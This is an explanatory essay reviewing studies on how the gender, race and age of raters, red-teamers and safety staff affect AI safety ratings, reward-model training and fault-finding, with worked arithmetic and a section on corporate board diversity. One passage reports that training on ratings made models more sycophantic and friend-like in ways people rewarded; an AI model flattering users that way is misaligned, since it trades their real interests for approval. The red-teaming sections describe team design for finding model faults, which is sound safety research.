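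Women and men differed by 0.2 standard deviations, slightly less than the gap of about 0.3 in recent polls on AI. The interval around this estimate just includes zero, but with 134 women and 117 men, the study would usually have missed a gap smaller than about 0.35.

East Asian raters flagged clearly fewer conversations than white raters did, so white raters were not the least worried group. Black and Latino raters were hard to distinguish from white raters. This pattern is closer to the recent American polls, in which Asian adults were the most hopeful about AI, than to the hazard surveys of the 1990s.

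The largest gap in the table may reflect country more than race. Many of the South Asian raters were probably in India, and the model didn't include where raters lived. The Indigenous group had only ten members, so one or two unusual raters could have changed its result a lot.

Age had a clearer effect. Raters from Generation X or older scored roughly 0.6 standard deviations below those from Generation Z, meaning that they called fewer conversations unsafe. (One passage in the paper states the reverse, but its tables and its conclusion agree with each other.)

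Homan and colleagues mainly emphasize combinations of traits. Among white and South Asian raters, women flagged more conversations as unsafe than men did, but among East Asian raters women flagged fewer. Only the East Asian result clearly differed from the pattern for white raters, and it depends on the women in a group of just 24 East Asian raters. Indigenous raters also seemed to react more strongly to severe content. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose 33 points, from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for white raters.

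The researchers conclude that race matters mainly in combination with other traits, but this is partly a result of how they set up the fuller model. In that model, the figure for South Asian raters describes only college-educated men in the first round of ratings, so a weak figure doesn't mean that South Asian raters as a whole judged safety as white raters did. Adding combinations of traits also hardly improved the model's fit, as it accounted for 60% of the variation in verdicts with or without them. Most of that 60% came from differences between individual raters and between conversations.

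### One conversation, two possible verdicts

Homan and colleagues begin with a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 white raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

Suppose a developer recruits only from these two groups and treats a reply as unsafe when more than half of the raters do. If *b* is the share of Black raters in the pool, the share of "unsafe" ratings is

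0.36(1 − *b*) + 0.70*b* = 0.36 + 0.34*b*

This exceeds 0.5 when *b* is greater than 0.14 / 0.34, or about 41%. If the pool were 30% Black, 46% of raters would call the reply unsafe and it would pass, but if the pool were half Black, 53% would call it unsafe and it would be rejected.

The change is less abrupt with the small panels that developers normally use. A majority of five randomly chosen white raters would rate the item unsafe about 25% of the time, compared with about 84% for five Black raters. In a mixed pool, the result would depend heavily on which raters were assigned the item.

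These numbers are much less certain than they look. The standard error of the 34-point gap is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 25 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 23) ≈ 0.135

or nearly 14 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points to 60. The 41% is shakier still. Each group's own figure could easily be off by 10 points. If the true figure for white raters were 46%, the verdict would change once 17% of the pool was Black. If instead the true figure for Black raters were 60%, it would change at 58%.

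Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation to illustrate a difference. Among 350 conversations, a few would probably show a gap this wide by chance even if Black and white raters judged danger the same way. Across all the conversations, the estimated gap between the two groups was only about 0.1 standard deviations. The oldest raters were also more likely than the youngest to call this reply unsafe (67% versus 55%), which is the reverse of the general pattern.

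A real difference is still plausible, given the subject. Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters are more sensitive to lynching because of generations of racial violence against Black Americans. But about 64% of the other 56 raters, who were neither Black nor white, also called the reply unsafe, so on this item the white raters differed from the others. Gender mattered little, with 61% of women and 55% of men calling the reply unsafe.

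### Ratings of AI-generated images

Google researchers repeated the approach with images AI-generated from written prompts. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presented the full dataset, called DIVE. The two papers use the same ratings, so they count as one study.

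The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups of about equal size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 images with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The researchers chose images that earlier raters, trained in safety policy, had disagreed about, so ordinary images would probably divide people less.

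Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, give the average scores from the same study, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Latino | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |

White raters gave the lowest scores on both questions, a pattern closer to the white male effect than anything in the DICES results. But the gaps are modest. On harm to oneself, a woman's rating had a 55% chance of being higher than a man's, where 50% would mean no difference, and a Black rater's had a 57% chance of being higher than a white rater's. If ratings followed bell curves, those figures would correspond to about 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations, within the range Nelson found between men and women for single hazards in the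 1990s. Generations hardly differed (50.3%), although age had been one of the clearest predictors for conversations.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement among members of each group by their agreement with outsiders. The ratio for white men was 1.02, which means they agreed with one another barely more than with everyone else. The ratio was highest for Black members of Generation Z (1.39) and Black millennials (1.30). A researcher who compared only men with women, or only young with old, would not have seen how distinctive these two groups were.

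To see whether such differences change verdicts, the researchers simulated pairs of five-person panels, one drawn from a group and the other from outside it. They averaged each panel's scores and counted the images that one panel would usually reject and the other would pass. Panels of women rejected 9 to 14 images of each type (sexual, violent or biased) that panels of men would usually have passed. Panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters rejected 24 to 28 of the 450 biased images that panels of other people would have passed. Even among images selected for disagreement, changing a panel's gender or ethnicity changed the verdict on perhaps one in twenty.

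The disagreement between ordinary raters and specialists was larger. In the 2024 paper, most of the trained raters considered 25% of the images safe that the diverse pool considered unsafe, often because of stereotypes. In DICES, the specialists were stricter. For 30% of the 350 conversations, they answered "unsafe" while most ordinary raters answered "safe," and the reverse happened for 4%. The shares depend on where the researchers drew the line for "unsafe," but a rater's training and instructions seem to matter more than gender or race. The researchers didn't record the trained image raters' demographics, so demographic differences could also explain some of the gap in the image ratings.

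Reactions to pictures of one's own group don't seem to be the main cause of the differences between groups. Many of the sexual images showed women, which could have led women to give higher scores. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by measuring how far each group's score for harm to others exceeded its score for harm to self. This gap was about 0.16 points larger among men than among women, and it was still 0.14 points larger after they removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. The corresponding comparison between white and nonwhite raters was also almost the same after they removed 200 images about race and nationality. However, the remaining images could still have shown women and nonwhite people in other settings.

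### Evidence that demographics matter little

Other researchers have found that gender, race and age predict very little about a person's ratings. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI model, from 0 to 100. The design resembles that of DICES, but the raters judged users' requests instead of a chatbot's replies.

Features of the requests, such as whether they involved child abuse or crime, accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% once Li and colleagues allowed for combinations. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race had no clear effect of its own. Recent polls would lead one to expect higher ratings from liberals, because they worry more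 about AI than conservatives do.

Li and colleagues describe most of these traits as significant predictors, but the model behind that result adjusted only for differences between requests, not between individual raters. With just 100 people, a few who rated everything high or low could make a trait look important.

This problem may explain some of the conflict between studies. In 2023, Jiaxin Pei and David Jurgens reported that raters' gender and age, among other traits, affected how offensive they found Reddit comments. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed those ratings with a separate baseline for each rater and found that no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. They found the same for a second dataset, on hate speech. According to them, a 2022 study by Laura Biester and colleagues found no differences between male and female raters on several language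 tasks.

Attitudes predicted ratings better in two other datasets that Maurer and colleagues examined. In one, they randomly split more than 4,000 raters from several countries into two halves. How much a rater cared about protecting vulnerable people was the only personal trait that clearly predicted ratings by itself in both halves. In the other dataset, the best predictors were whether a rater was fine with seeing a comment and whether the rater wanted the site to remove it. These predictors are weaker evidence that attitudes matter, because wanting a comment removed is close to judging it toxic.

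Their method is also biased toward finding no effect. It pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero so that only the strongest of several thousand possible predictors remain. Such an analysis could easily miss a gender gap of 0.2 standard deviations.

The same attitudes can also raise ratings for some content and lower them for other content. According to Maurer and colleagues' summary of a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and others, conservative raters found anti-Black posts less toxic than other raters did and posts in African American English more toxic. In the hate speech data, older people gave lower ratings than younger ones if they were conservative and higher ratings if they were liberal. Comparing old and young raters without accounting for politics would average out these differences and could show almost no effect of age.

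### Predicting a person from a group

The studies that find group differences and those that find weak demographic predictors conflict less than they seem to. A gap of 0.25 standard deviations between two equally large groups accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in individual ratings, so Li and colleagues' 2.3% is compatible with gaps as large as those in the image study. Their requests also ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous, so most of the variation was bound to come from the requests.

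Guessing one rater's view from a gap of that size would be the ecological fallacy. Such guesses often fail even when the groups are far apart, as they were on the lynching conversation. About 25 of the 48 Black and white raters called the reply unsafe, so guessing "unsafe" for everyone would be right about 25 times. Guessing "unsafe" for every Black rater and "not unsafe" for every white rater would be right about 32 times, or two-thirds of the time. With a more typical gap of 0.2 standard deviations, knowing a person's group would raise the accuracy of a guess from 50% to about 54% on an evenly divided item.

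Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found the same limit in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, where they trained models to predict how individual people would label comments for toxicity. Adding components that could learn each demographic group's labeling patterns didn't significantly improve the predictions. They conclude that a person's ratings depend on much more than demographics.

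A trait that predicts little about an individual's ratings can still shift the average of a large pool, because individual quirks cancel out while a difference between groups remains. If women rate an item 0.2 standard deviations higher than men, replacing an all-male pool with an all-female one raises the average by 0.2, whatever the pool's size. In a panel of five, chance in who gets the item typically moves the average by about 0.45 standard deviations, more than twice as much. In a pool of 100, chance moves it by only 0.1, half as much.

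A developer with small panels would therefore get more consistent verdicts by adding raters than by changing their demographics. In a large panel, a skewed mix of raters becomes the bigger problem, because adding more of the same kind won't correct it. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting broadly and in larger numbers. When money is short, they recommend having each person rate fewer items so that more people can rate each one.

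### Which content and which questions

Differences between groups can change a verdict only on items people disagree about. In the study by Li and colleagues, raters disagreed most about requests of moderate to fairly high harm, such as a question asking which objects, according to academic research, people most often use to injure themselves. Any pool of raters would probably reject a request for help with trafficking children.

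Raters' ethnicity made the most difference when they judged images for stereotypes and other bias. Black, Latino and South Asian raters each flagged biased images that other people tended to pass, while white raters missed 17 that nonwhite raters flagged. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and sexual images that others passed. Generation Z raters flagged more bias than older raters, but the generations differed little over sexual or violent images.

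Maurer and colleagues found signs that women gave higher ratings than men to written comments containing slurs about prostitution, which mostly target women. They suggest collecting more ratings from women of varied backgrounds on such comments, and fewer on material that everyone judges alike. Li and colleagues found no clear overall effect of race. Race did slightly change how much weight people gave to harm to children, which a test of race across all content would have missed.

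Differences between groups also depend on whose reaction raters are asked to judge. When Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful other people would find an image, instead of how harmful they found it themselves, the chance that a woman would rate it higher than a man fell from 55% to 52%, and the chance that a Black rater would rate it higher than a white rater fell from 57% to 53%. White raters' scores were 0.34 points higher on average when they rated for others, compared with an increase of only 0.14 for Black raters.

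In the 1997–98 hazard survey, by comparison, asking about risk to "you and your family" instead of the American public barely changed the pattern. But those respondents gave their own judgment of the danger to the public, while the image raters had to guess how other people would react. People who react differently may still make similar guesses about others' reactions. A developer will probably see less disagreement between groups if it asks raters what others would find harmful than if it asks what they find harmful themselves.

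## Training and red-teaming experiments: does changing the people change the result?

Raters from different groups usually disagree only slightly about what is unsafe, but training a model on their ratings can shrink or magnify these differences. In red-teaming, by contrast, one person can be enough to expose a flaw in the model.

### How ratings become behavior

A reward model makes its predictions by giving each answer a number, its reward. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which can also be written as a logistic function:

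P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))]

How often people choose A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time, and if A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73% of the time.

The formula has no term for who the raters are. Suppose 95% of raters choose A with probability 0.6, and a minority of 5% choose it with probability 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.575, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.575 / 0.425), or 0.30. If the minority makes up 20% of the pool, the pooled probability is 0.50 and the gap is zero.

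The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high rewards while staying close to its original behavior. A setting called β controls how close it stays. In theory, if A and B were equally likely before training, the odds of the chatbot giving A instead of B afterward are exp(gap / β). With β at 0.1, a common choice, the example works out as follows:

| Minority's share of raters | Pooled preference for A | Reward gap | Chatbot gives A after training |
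|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 5% | 57.5% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Training can therefore turn a close split among raters into nearly uniform model behavior. A 5% minority barely affects the outcome, however strongly it objects to A, while a 30% minority reverses it. The effect is less extreme in real training, because developers stop it early and one model has to fit many thousands of comparisons.

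Real groups also differ much less than these two. Suppose women prefer the more cautious of two answers 60% of the time and men 52%, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Raising the share of women in the pool from 30% to 50% would increase the reward gap from 0.18 to 0.24, and the chatbot would give the cautious answer 92% of the time instead of 85%. Changing the mix of raters would change which answer the chatbot gives more often only if the pool's preferences were almost evenly split between the two answers.

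### Early comparisons with opinion polls

Researchers first studied whose views models reflect by asking finished models opinion-poll questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) scores how closely a model's answers match those of different groups of Americans, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had no training on human feedback, scored 0.810 with people who hadn't finished high school and 0.784 with people who had a postgraduate degree. A later model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, matched the postgraduate group better, scoring 0.664 with the first group and 0.703 with the second.

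The later model also matched every educational group less well than davinci did. Feedback training could explain this if it makes a model settle on one answer, since such a model will be a poor match for any group whose members disagree. The comparison can't show whether the raters' views caused the reversal, because the two models differed in other ways.

Elle put similar questions to seven open reward models. The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. On one set of questions, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models. But the groups tended to fall in a similar order from best to worst matched, with an average correlation of 0.67 between pairs of models. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, whereas text-davinci-003 had been closest to postgraduates. Elle found no evidence that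 prompting the reward models to favor a particular group's preferences overcame their biases.

Training depends on how a reward model ranks answers, and two reward models could both match southerners best while preferring different answers to many questions. So Elle's argument that the consistent ranking of groups matters because training depends on relative rewards doesn't quite follow. Neither study varied who gave the feedback, so neither could show what a different group of raters would have produced.

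### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did vary the raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies that a model without safety training had written to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

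The researchers then trained separate copies of seven fairly small open models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black people. Both groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model but relies on the same logistic formula. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' replies from 0 to 1.

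| Groups compared | Quality | Gap between raters (standard deviations, calculated) | Gap between trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women rated it 0.11 higher | Women's models 0.035 lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Liberals rated it 0.13 lower | Liberals' models 0.049 higher |
| White and Black people | Emotional awareness | White people rated it 0.20 lower | White people's models 0.046 higher |

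All the gaps were statistically significant. In each comparison, the model trained on feedback from the group that judged the original replies more harshly scored better. Men's toxicity ratings were only slightly lower than women's. The "18% less toxic" that Ali and colleagues report for men is a difference in the odds of giving a higher toxicity rating.

The effect on the models was small too. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, and the difference between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's was about a seventh of that. If the effect is proportional to the share of women among the raters, raising that share from 30% to 50% would lower toxicity by only 0.007.

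How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for taking a majority vote on each reply and 0.039 for using only the replies on which all raters agreed. Converting the five-point ratings to yes or no, which reduced toxicity by 0.198, also weakened the effect more than switching from women's ratings to men's.

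Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is a useful signal. Keeping every rating may have worked better partly because it provided more training data. But averaging the ratings gave only one score per reply, as the majority vote did, and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. The majority vote probably did badly because each reply had only about three raters choosing among five options. Ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random. Using one randomly chosen rating for each reply did almost as well as the vote, reducing toxicity by 0.146.

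There are two reasons to be careful with the group results. First, all seven models in a group were trained on ratings from the same people, so their agreement doesn't show that another sample of women and men would produce the same gap. Second, each person rated a random handful of replies, so the women and men rated somewhat different material. Training models on random halves of the raters would show how large a gap chance alone can produce. The comparison by race is the least reliable, since the study included only 138 Black participants.

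Second, the score depends on the judge. Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the original replies than white raters did, while GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores for it to the models trained on white people's ratings. Its scoring may be closer to how the white raters judge emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 of its scores and agreed with 85% of them, but Black and white participants did not rate the models trained on their own feedback, so the experiment shows that a group's ratings can change a model but not that the group would prefer the result.

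### Panels, pools and personal models

Ratings also help developers choose between finished models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) simulated that choice in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They had collected ratings of 21 models from 1,500 people in 75 countries, including about 300 people each from the United States and Britain selected to resemble their national populations. In the simulation, a panel picked the model it rated highest, and everyone else had to use it.

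In the American data, large panels chose better models for the public than small ones did, and panels of 100 men chose worse than panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white people chose slightly better for the public as a whole than mixed panels, but left nonwhite people worse off, so an average over the whole population can hide a loss to a minority. Even the most popular model was the favorite of only 45% of people when they compared it with three others.

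Two years later, 530 of these people returned to judge models without knowing which was which. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model from Meta with one trained further on everyone's pooled earlier ratings and one that also adapted to each person's own ratings. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher than the standard model, and the personal one 5.8 points higher.

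Three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from pooled ratings. If a person's own ratings add only 1.5 points, ratings from other people of the same gender or race would probably add less, though a better method of personalizing models might produce a larger gain. In a fourth version, the researchers gave the model a description of the user, sometimes only basic demographics. People liked this version less than the standard model, partly because its replies were shorter.

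Kirk and colleagues didn't train a model on ratings from a less diverse pool for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that the pool's diversity mattered. Much of the pooled model's advantage also came from writing longer answers. And training on ratings made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, which people rewarded even though it may be bad for them. Recruiting a wider range of raters won't correct a fault that people in most groups like.

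Raters also can't teach a model a preference that none of the available answers expresses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that the usual way of collecting ratings misses some preferences for this reason. According to Ali and colleagues, the study compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries, and the models' answers varied much less than the people's preferences. If both answers to a question about religion take the same view, for example, it makes little difference who chooses between them.

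### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also replace many of the raters with an AI model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles. A model uses these to criticize and revise its own answers, and then to choose the better of two answers. Developers train the reward model on those choices, as they otherwise would on human ratings.

This gives the people who write the principles much of the influence that raters had. In the example at the start of this section, a minority of 5% lowered the reward gap from 0.41 to 0.30. If a principle describes that minority's objection, the AI judge can apply it to every comparison, as if all the raters shared it. If no principle covers the objection, the minority may have no influence, and recruiting more raters from that group won't help.

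*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. That is an advantage, but people can't tell from a principle alone how a model will apply it. Under a rule against harmful stereotypes, for example, the AI judge still has to decide which stereotypes are harmful, and its idea of harm comes from its training, which may have included human ratings.

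*C3AI* (2025) describes earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, but that specific principles gave finer control over its behavior. People who write detailed rules therefore probably have more influence over a model's behavior than those who write broad ones.

A developer might instead ask an AI model to imitate a diverse pool of raters. Kirk and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study by having OpenAI's GPT-4o play each participant, based on that person's demographics and stated values. The imitations reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost exactly. But given the same conversations as the real person, they picked that person's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. The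 imitations were also much more alike than the real people were, so a developer who relied on them would lose much of the disagreement a diverse pool is meant to provide.

### Asking the public

If the people who write principles have so much influence, a developer could let the public help write them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants proposed rules for an AI model and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers selected rules based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result.

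The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. So changing who wrote the principles changed the model, although the researchers still decided how to merge and word the public's proposals. *C3AI* points out that research had not yet examined how far such a model follows any particular principle, which makes it hard to trace the lower bias to specific proposals.

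Voting on rules doesn't stop minorities from being overruled either, because the process is a kind of majority rule, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes. A minority can propose a rule and explain it, which a rater choosing between two answers can't do, but the rule still needs support from other people.

OpenAI has consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI used their answers to make some changes.

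Broad agreement in a sample of this size reveals little about the views of small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in the sample, and all of them could object to a rule without noticeably lowering overall agreement. OpenAI decided which changes to adopt, so the survey let the public influence the company's rules but not control them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that the company is still investing in.

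### Searching for faults

The arithmetic of red-teaming is quite different. Suppose 2% of people in one group would notice a certain fault, compared with 20% of people in another. The chance that at least one of ten testers from the first group finds it is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

With seven testers from the first group and three from the second, it is

1 − 0.98⁷ × 0.80³ = 56%

A developer using only the first group would need about 40 testers to do as well. Even one tester from the second group, working with nine from the first, would raise the chance from 18% to 33%.

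The same change would probably not alter the result in a rating pool. If people objected to an answer at these rates, replacing three raters in ten would raise the expected share of objections from 2% to 7.4%, and the answer would still easily pass a majority vote.

Replacing testers can make a team worse at finding other faults, because the first group may be better at noticing them. Suppose 20% of the first group and 2% of the second would notice another fault. Ten testers from the first group would find it 89% of the time, and the mixed team 80% of the time. The mixed team is therefore 9 percentage points less likely to find this fault, but 37 points more likely to find the first fault, because the last few testers from any one group add little to the chance of finding a fault.

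The benefit depends on a wide gap between the groups. If 10% of one group and 12% of the other would notice a fault, the same mixed team would find it 67% of the time instead of 65%. The calculation also assumes that testers work independently. Ten people who share ideas or follow the same instructions may search less widely.

### Matching testers to the groups at risk

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google researchers, tested whether people are better at exposing prejudice against their own group. In the study, 225 US red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models. The instructions for each conversation specified a rule to try to make the model break. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also specified a target group by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of the target group to make half of these attempts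 and for other people to make the rest.

Matched testers got the model to break some rule in 41% of attempts, and other testers in 35%. For the rule specified in the instructions, the rates were 26% and 29%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The first difference is compatible with anything from a disadvantage of about 1 percentage point to an advantage of about 13, so a moderate benefit of matching is still possible.

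Matching made a clearer difference when people judged the conversations afterward. Members of the target group thought the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for other people. (One passage in the paper gives 30% for other people, but its tables give 38% or 39%.) The gap was significant for hate speech (50% versus 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% versus 41%). Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while other people more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark.

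The argument for diverse teams is that different people find different faults. The equal success rates don't refute it, because two groups could succeed equally often while exposing quite different problems. Weidinger and colleagues also told testers what to look for, which probably reduced any advantage from unusual ideas. A better test would give teams of different makeup the same model and amount of time, let them choose their own targets, and count the distinct faults each team found.

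The study suggests that instructions strongly affect what a red team finds. When the researchers sorted conversations from several projects by topic, about 25% of those from STAR fell into a category covering bias against women and related racial bias, compared with about 4% in an earlier Anthropic project and 1% in a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Both of those projects gave testers more freedom. A safety team that wants to find discrimination can therefore get much more testing for it by asking testers to look for it, whoever the testers are.

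In a smaller study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had faced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. Participants tested chatbots for bias against people like themselves in sessions of two hours or more. They used their experiences of discrimination to work out where the chatbots might be biased. Many found the work empowering, but it also caused stress and led some to think more negatively about their own group.

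The study had no comparison group of people from prestigious universities, so it can't show that the participants found more bias than others would have. It is also unclear how much of their skill came from belonging to the group, because the researchers had selected people who described earlier distress over the stereotype. These people may have thought about it more than most graduates of the same universities. Kim and colleagues also cite a project in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had missed, which suggests that a tester's profession can matter too.

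The emotional strain is a reason not to automatically assign people to test for prejudice against their own group. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews about red-teaming, warns that this work already falls disproportionately on marginalized people, often with little support from their employers.

Some researchers have had AI models do the testing by playing personas from different backgrounds. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), the personas' success depended on the motives the researchers gave them, not on demographic labels. Some of the personas were stereotypes, and one participant thought most of the prompts they produced sounded like an outsider describing a group. The paper recommends that members of the group portrayed review or help write such personas when the stakes are high.

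## Arguments over whose judgments should count

The argument for changing who makes AI safety judgments has four steps. First, groups differ in how much risk they perceive. Second, those differences survive the selection and training that turn members of the public into safety staff, red-teamers or raters. Third, changing the makeup of a team or rater pool therefore changes its decisions. Fourth, the new decisions are better, or developers owe them to the people AI affects. The argument fails if any step is false, though an employer may still have other reasons to hire differently.

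### Do the differences survive selection?

The evidence that groups perceive AI risk differently is good for gender but poor for race. American and British women are about 0.3 standard deviations more worried than men, but white Americans are at least as worried as Black and Hispanic Americans. So we can't assume that a mostly white team underestimates AI's dangers just because white men rated nuclear power and pesticides as less risky than other people did in the 1990s.

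A defender of the case can answer that groups don't have to differ in how much they worry overall, as long as they disagree about particular content. For example, Black, Latino and South Asian raters flagged biased images that other people tended to pass. This is a fair answer, but it narrows the case to changing who judges stereotypes. It doesn't support changing who judges whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

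Selection is a more serious problem, because people who go into AI safety seem to be unusually worried, and selecting for worry could remove nearly all of the gender gap. Scientific training alone doesn't seem to remove the gap, since it appeared in the surveys of scientists on nuclear risk. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein mentions that female toxicologists in Britain rated risks higher than their male colleagues did. But toxicologists probably don't enter their field because chemicals frighten them, whereas fear of AI is a common reason to work on AI safety. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers included too few women to show whether a gap remains.

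### Does a team's makeup change what it decides?

Even if a gap between men and women remains after selection, it might change few decisions. Suppose a team of nine votes on whether to delay a model's release, and 45% of eligible men would vote for a delay. If women are 0.3 standard deviations more worried, 57% of eligible women would. A team of eight men and one woman would then choose a delay 41% of the time, and a team of four men and five women would do so 54% of the time. If selection halves the gap, those figures fall to 39% and 46%. A team's makeup matters most on closely divided questions like this one. The calculation assumes that members don't influence one another.

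Company boards offer a real test, though of financial risk. Several studies have found that companies with more women on their boards take less risk. Vathunyoo Sila, Angelica Gonzalez and Jens Hagendorff examined this link in *Women on board* (2016). Bilney (2016) explains in a digest of their study that riskier companies are less likely to appoint women, and that women may prefer to work for safer ones. Either would produce the link even if the women on a board had no effect on how much risk the company took.

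Sila and colleagues therefore used a model that allows for a company's risk to affect whom it appoints, and for hidden differences between companies to affect both risk and appointments. They found no evidence that women directors influence equity risk, which is roughly how much a company's share price swings, and concluded that the earlier findings of lower risk came from differences between companies.

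Studies of banks don't show a consistent effect either. Renée Adams and Vanitha Ragunathan (2013) found that listed banks with more female directors did not take fewer risks around the financial crisis. *Executive board composition and bank risk taking* (2013) deals with selection differently, by looking only at changes in German banks' executive teams that followed mandatory retirements. Because these retirements depend on age, the bank's risk doesn't determine when a vacancy arises. Portfolio risk rose when such changes increased the share of women, though this effect was weaker than the effect of younger executives. But the bank still chose the successor, and a bank that planned to take more risk might have chosen differently.

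*Gender diversity and bank risk-taking*, a study of Italian banks, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that banks headed by women held more capital to absorb losses, although their loans were no safer, and attributes the extra capital to the women's greater risk aversion. But the study used ordinary regression, which can't easily rule out that cautious banks appoint more women. *Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms* (2024) lists published studies in which having women on boards raised risk, lowered it or made no difference. The studies that best account for selection don't support the idea that adding women makes a company more cautious.

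These results can't show which step of the argument failed. Women on a board might be more cautious than the men but have little influence. Or the women who become directors might be no more cautious than male directors, as Adams and Ragunathan suggest. A developer would need to know which, because hiring more women could still make its team more cautious in the first case, if the developer also gave them more authority, but not in the second.

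The board studies also measure how much risk a company takes, while a safety team's most important decisions may be about which dangers to study. Research on inventors is more relevant to those decisions. In 2021, Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson analyzed US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 and found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to focus on women's health. Women may have chosen jobs where they could work on women's health, so the result doesn't show that adding a woman to an existing team would change its subject. But an employer who lets staff choose their own projects could benefit from such self-selection.

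All of this research concerns gender, so it provides no evidence on whether changing a team's racial makeup would change how it handles risk. In AI, the experiments on ratings and training found small effects of both gender and race, and often larger effects of instructions and of how researchers combined the ratings.

### Are more worried people more accurate?

A different decision isn't necessarily a better one. Sunstein points out that Slovic's surveys don't show whether white men or other people have the facts right. Two people might agree that a pesticide will kill one in a million of those exposed, yet one calls that a slight risk and the other a high one because their standards differ. Or they might disagree about the number, and then at least one of them is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey that asks only for a rating.

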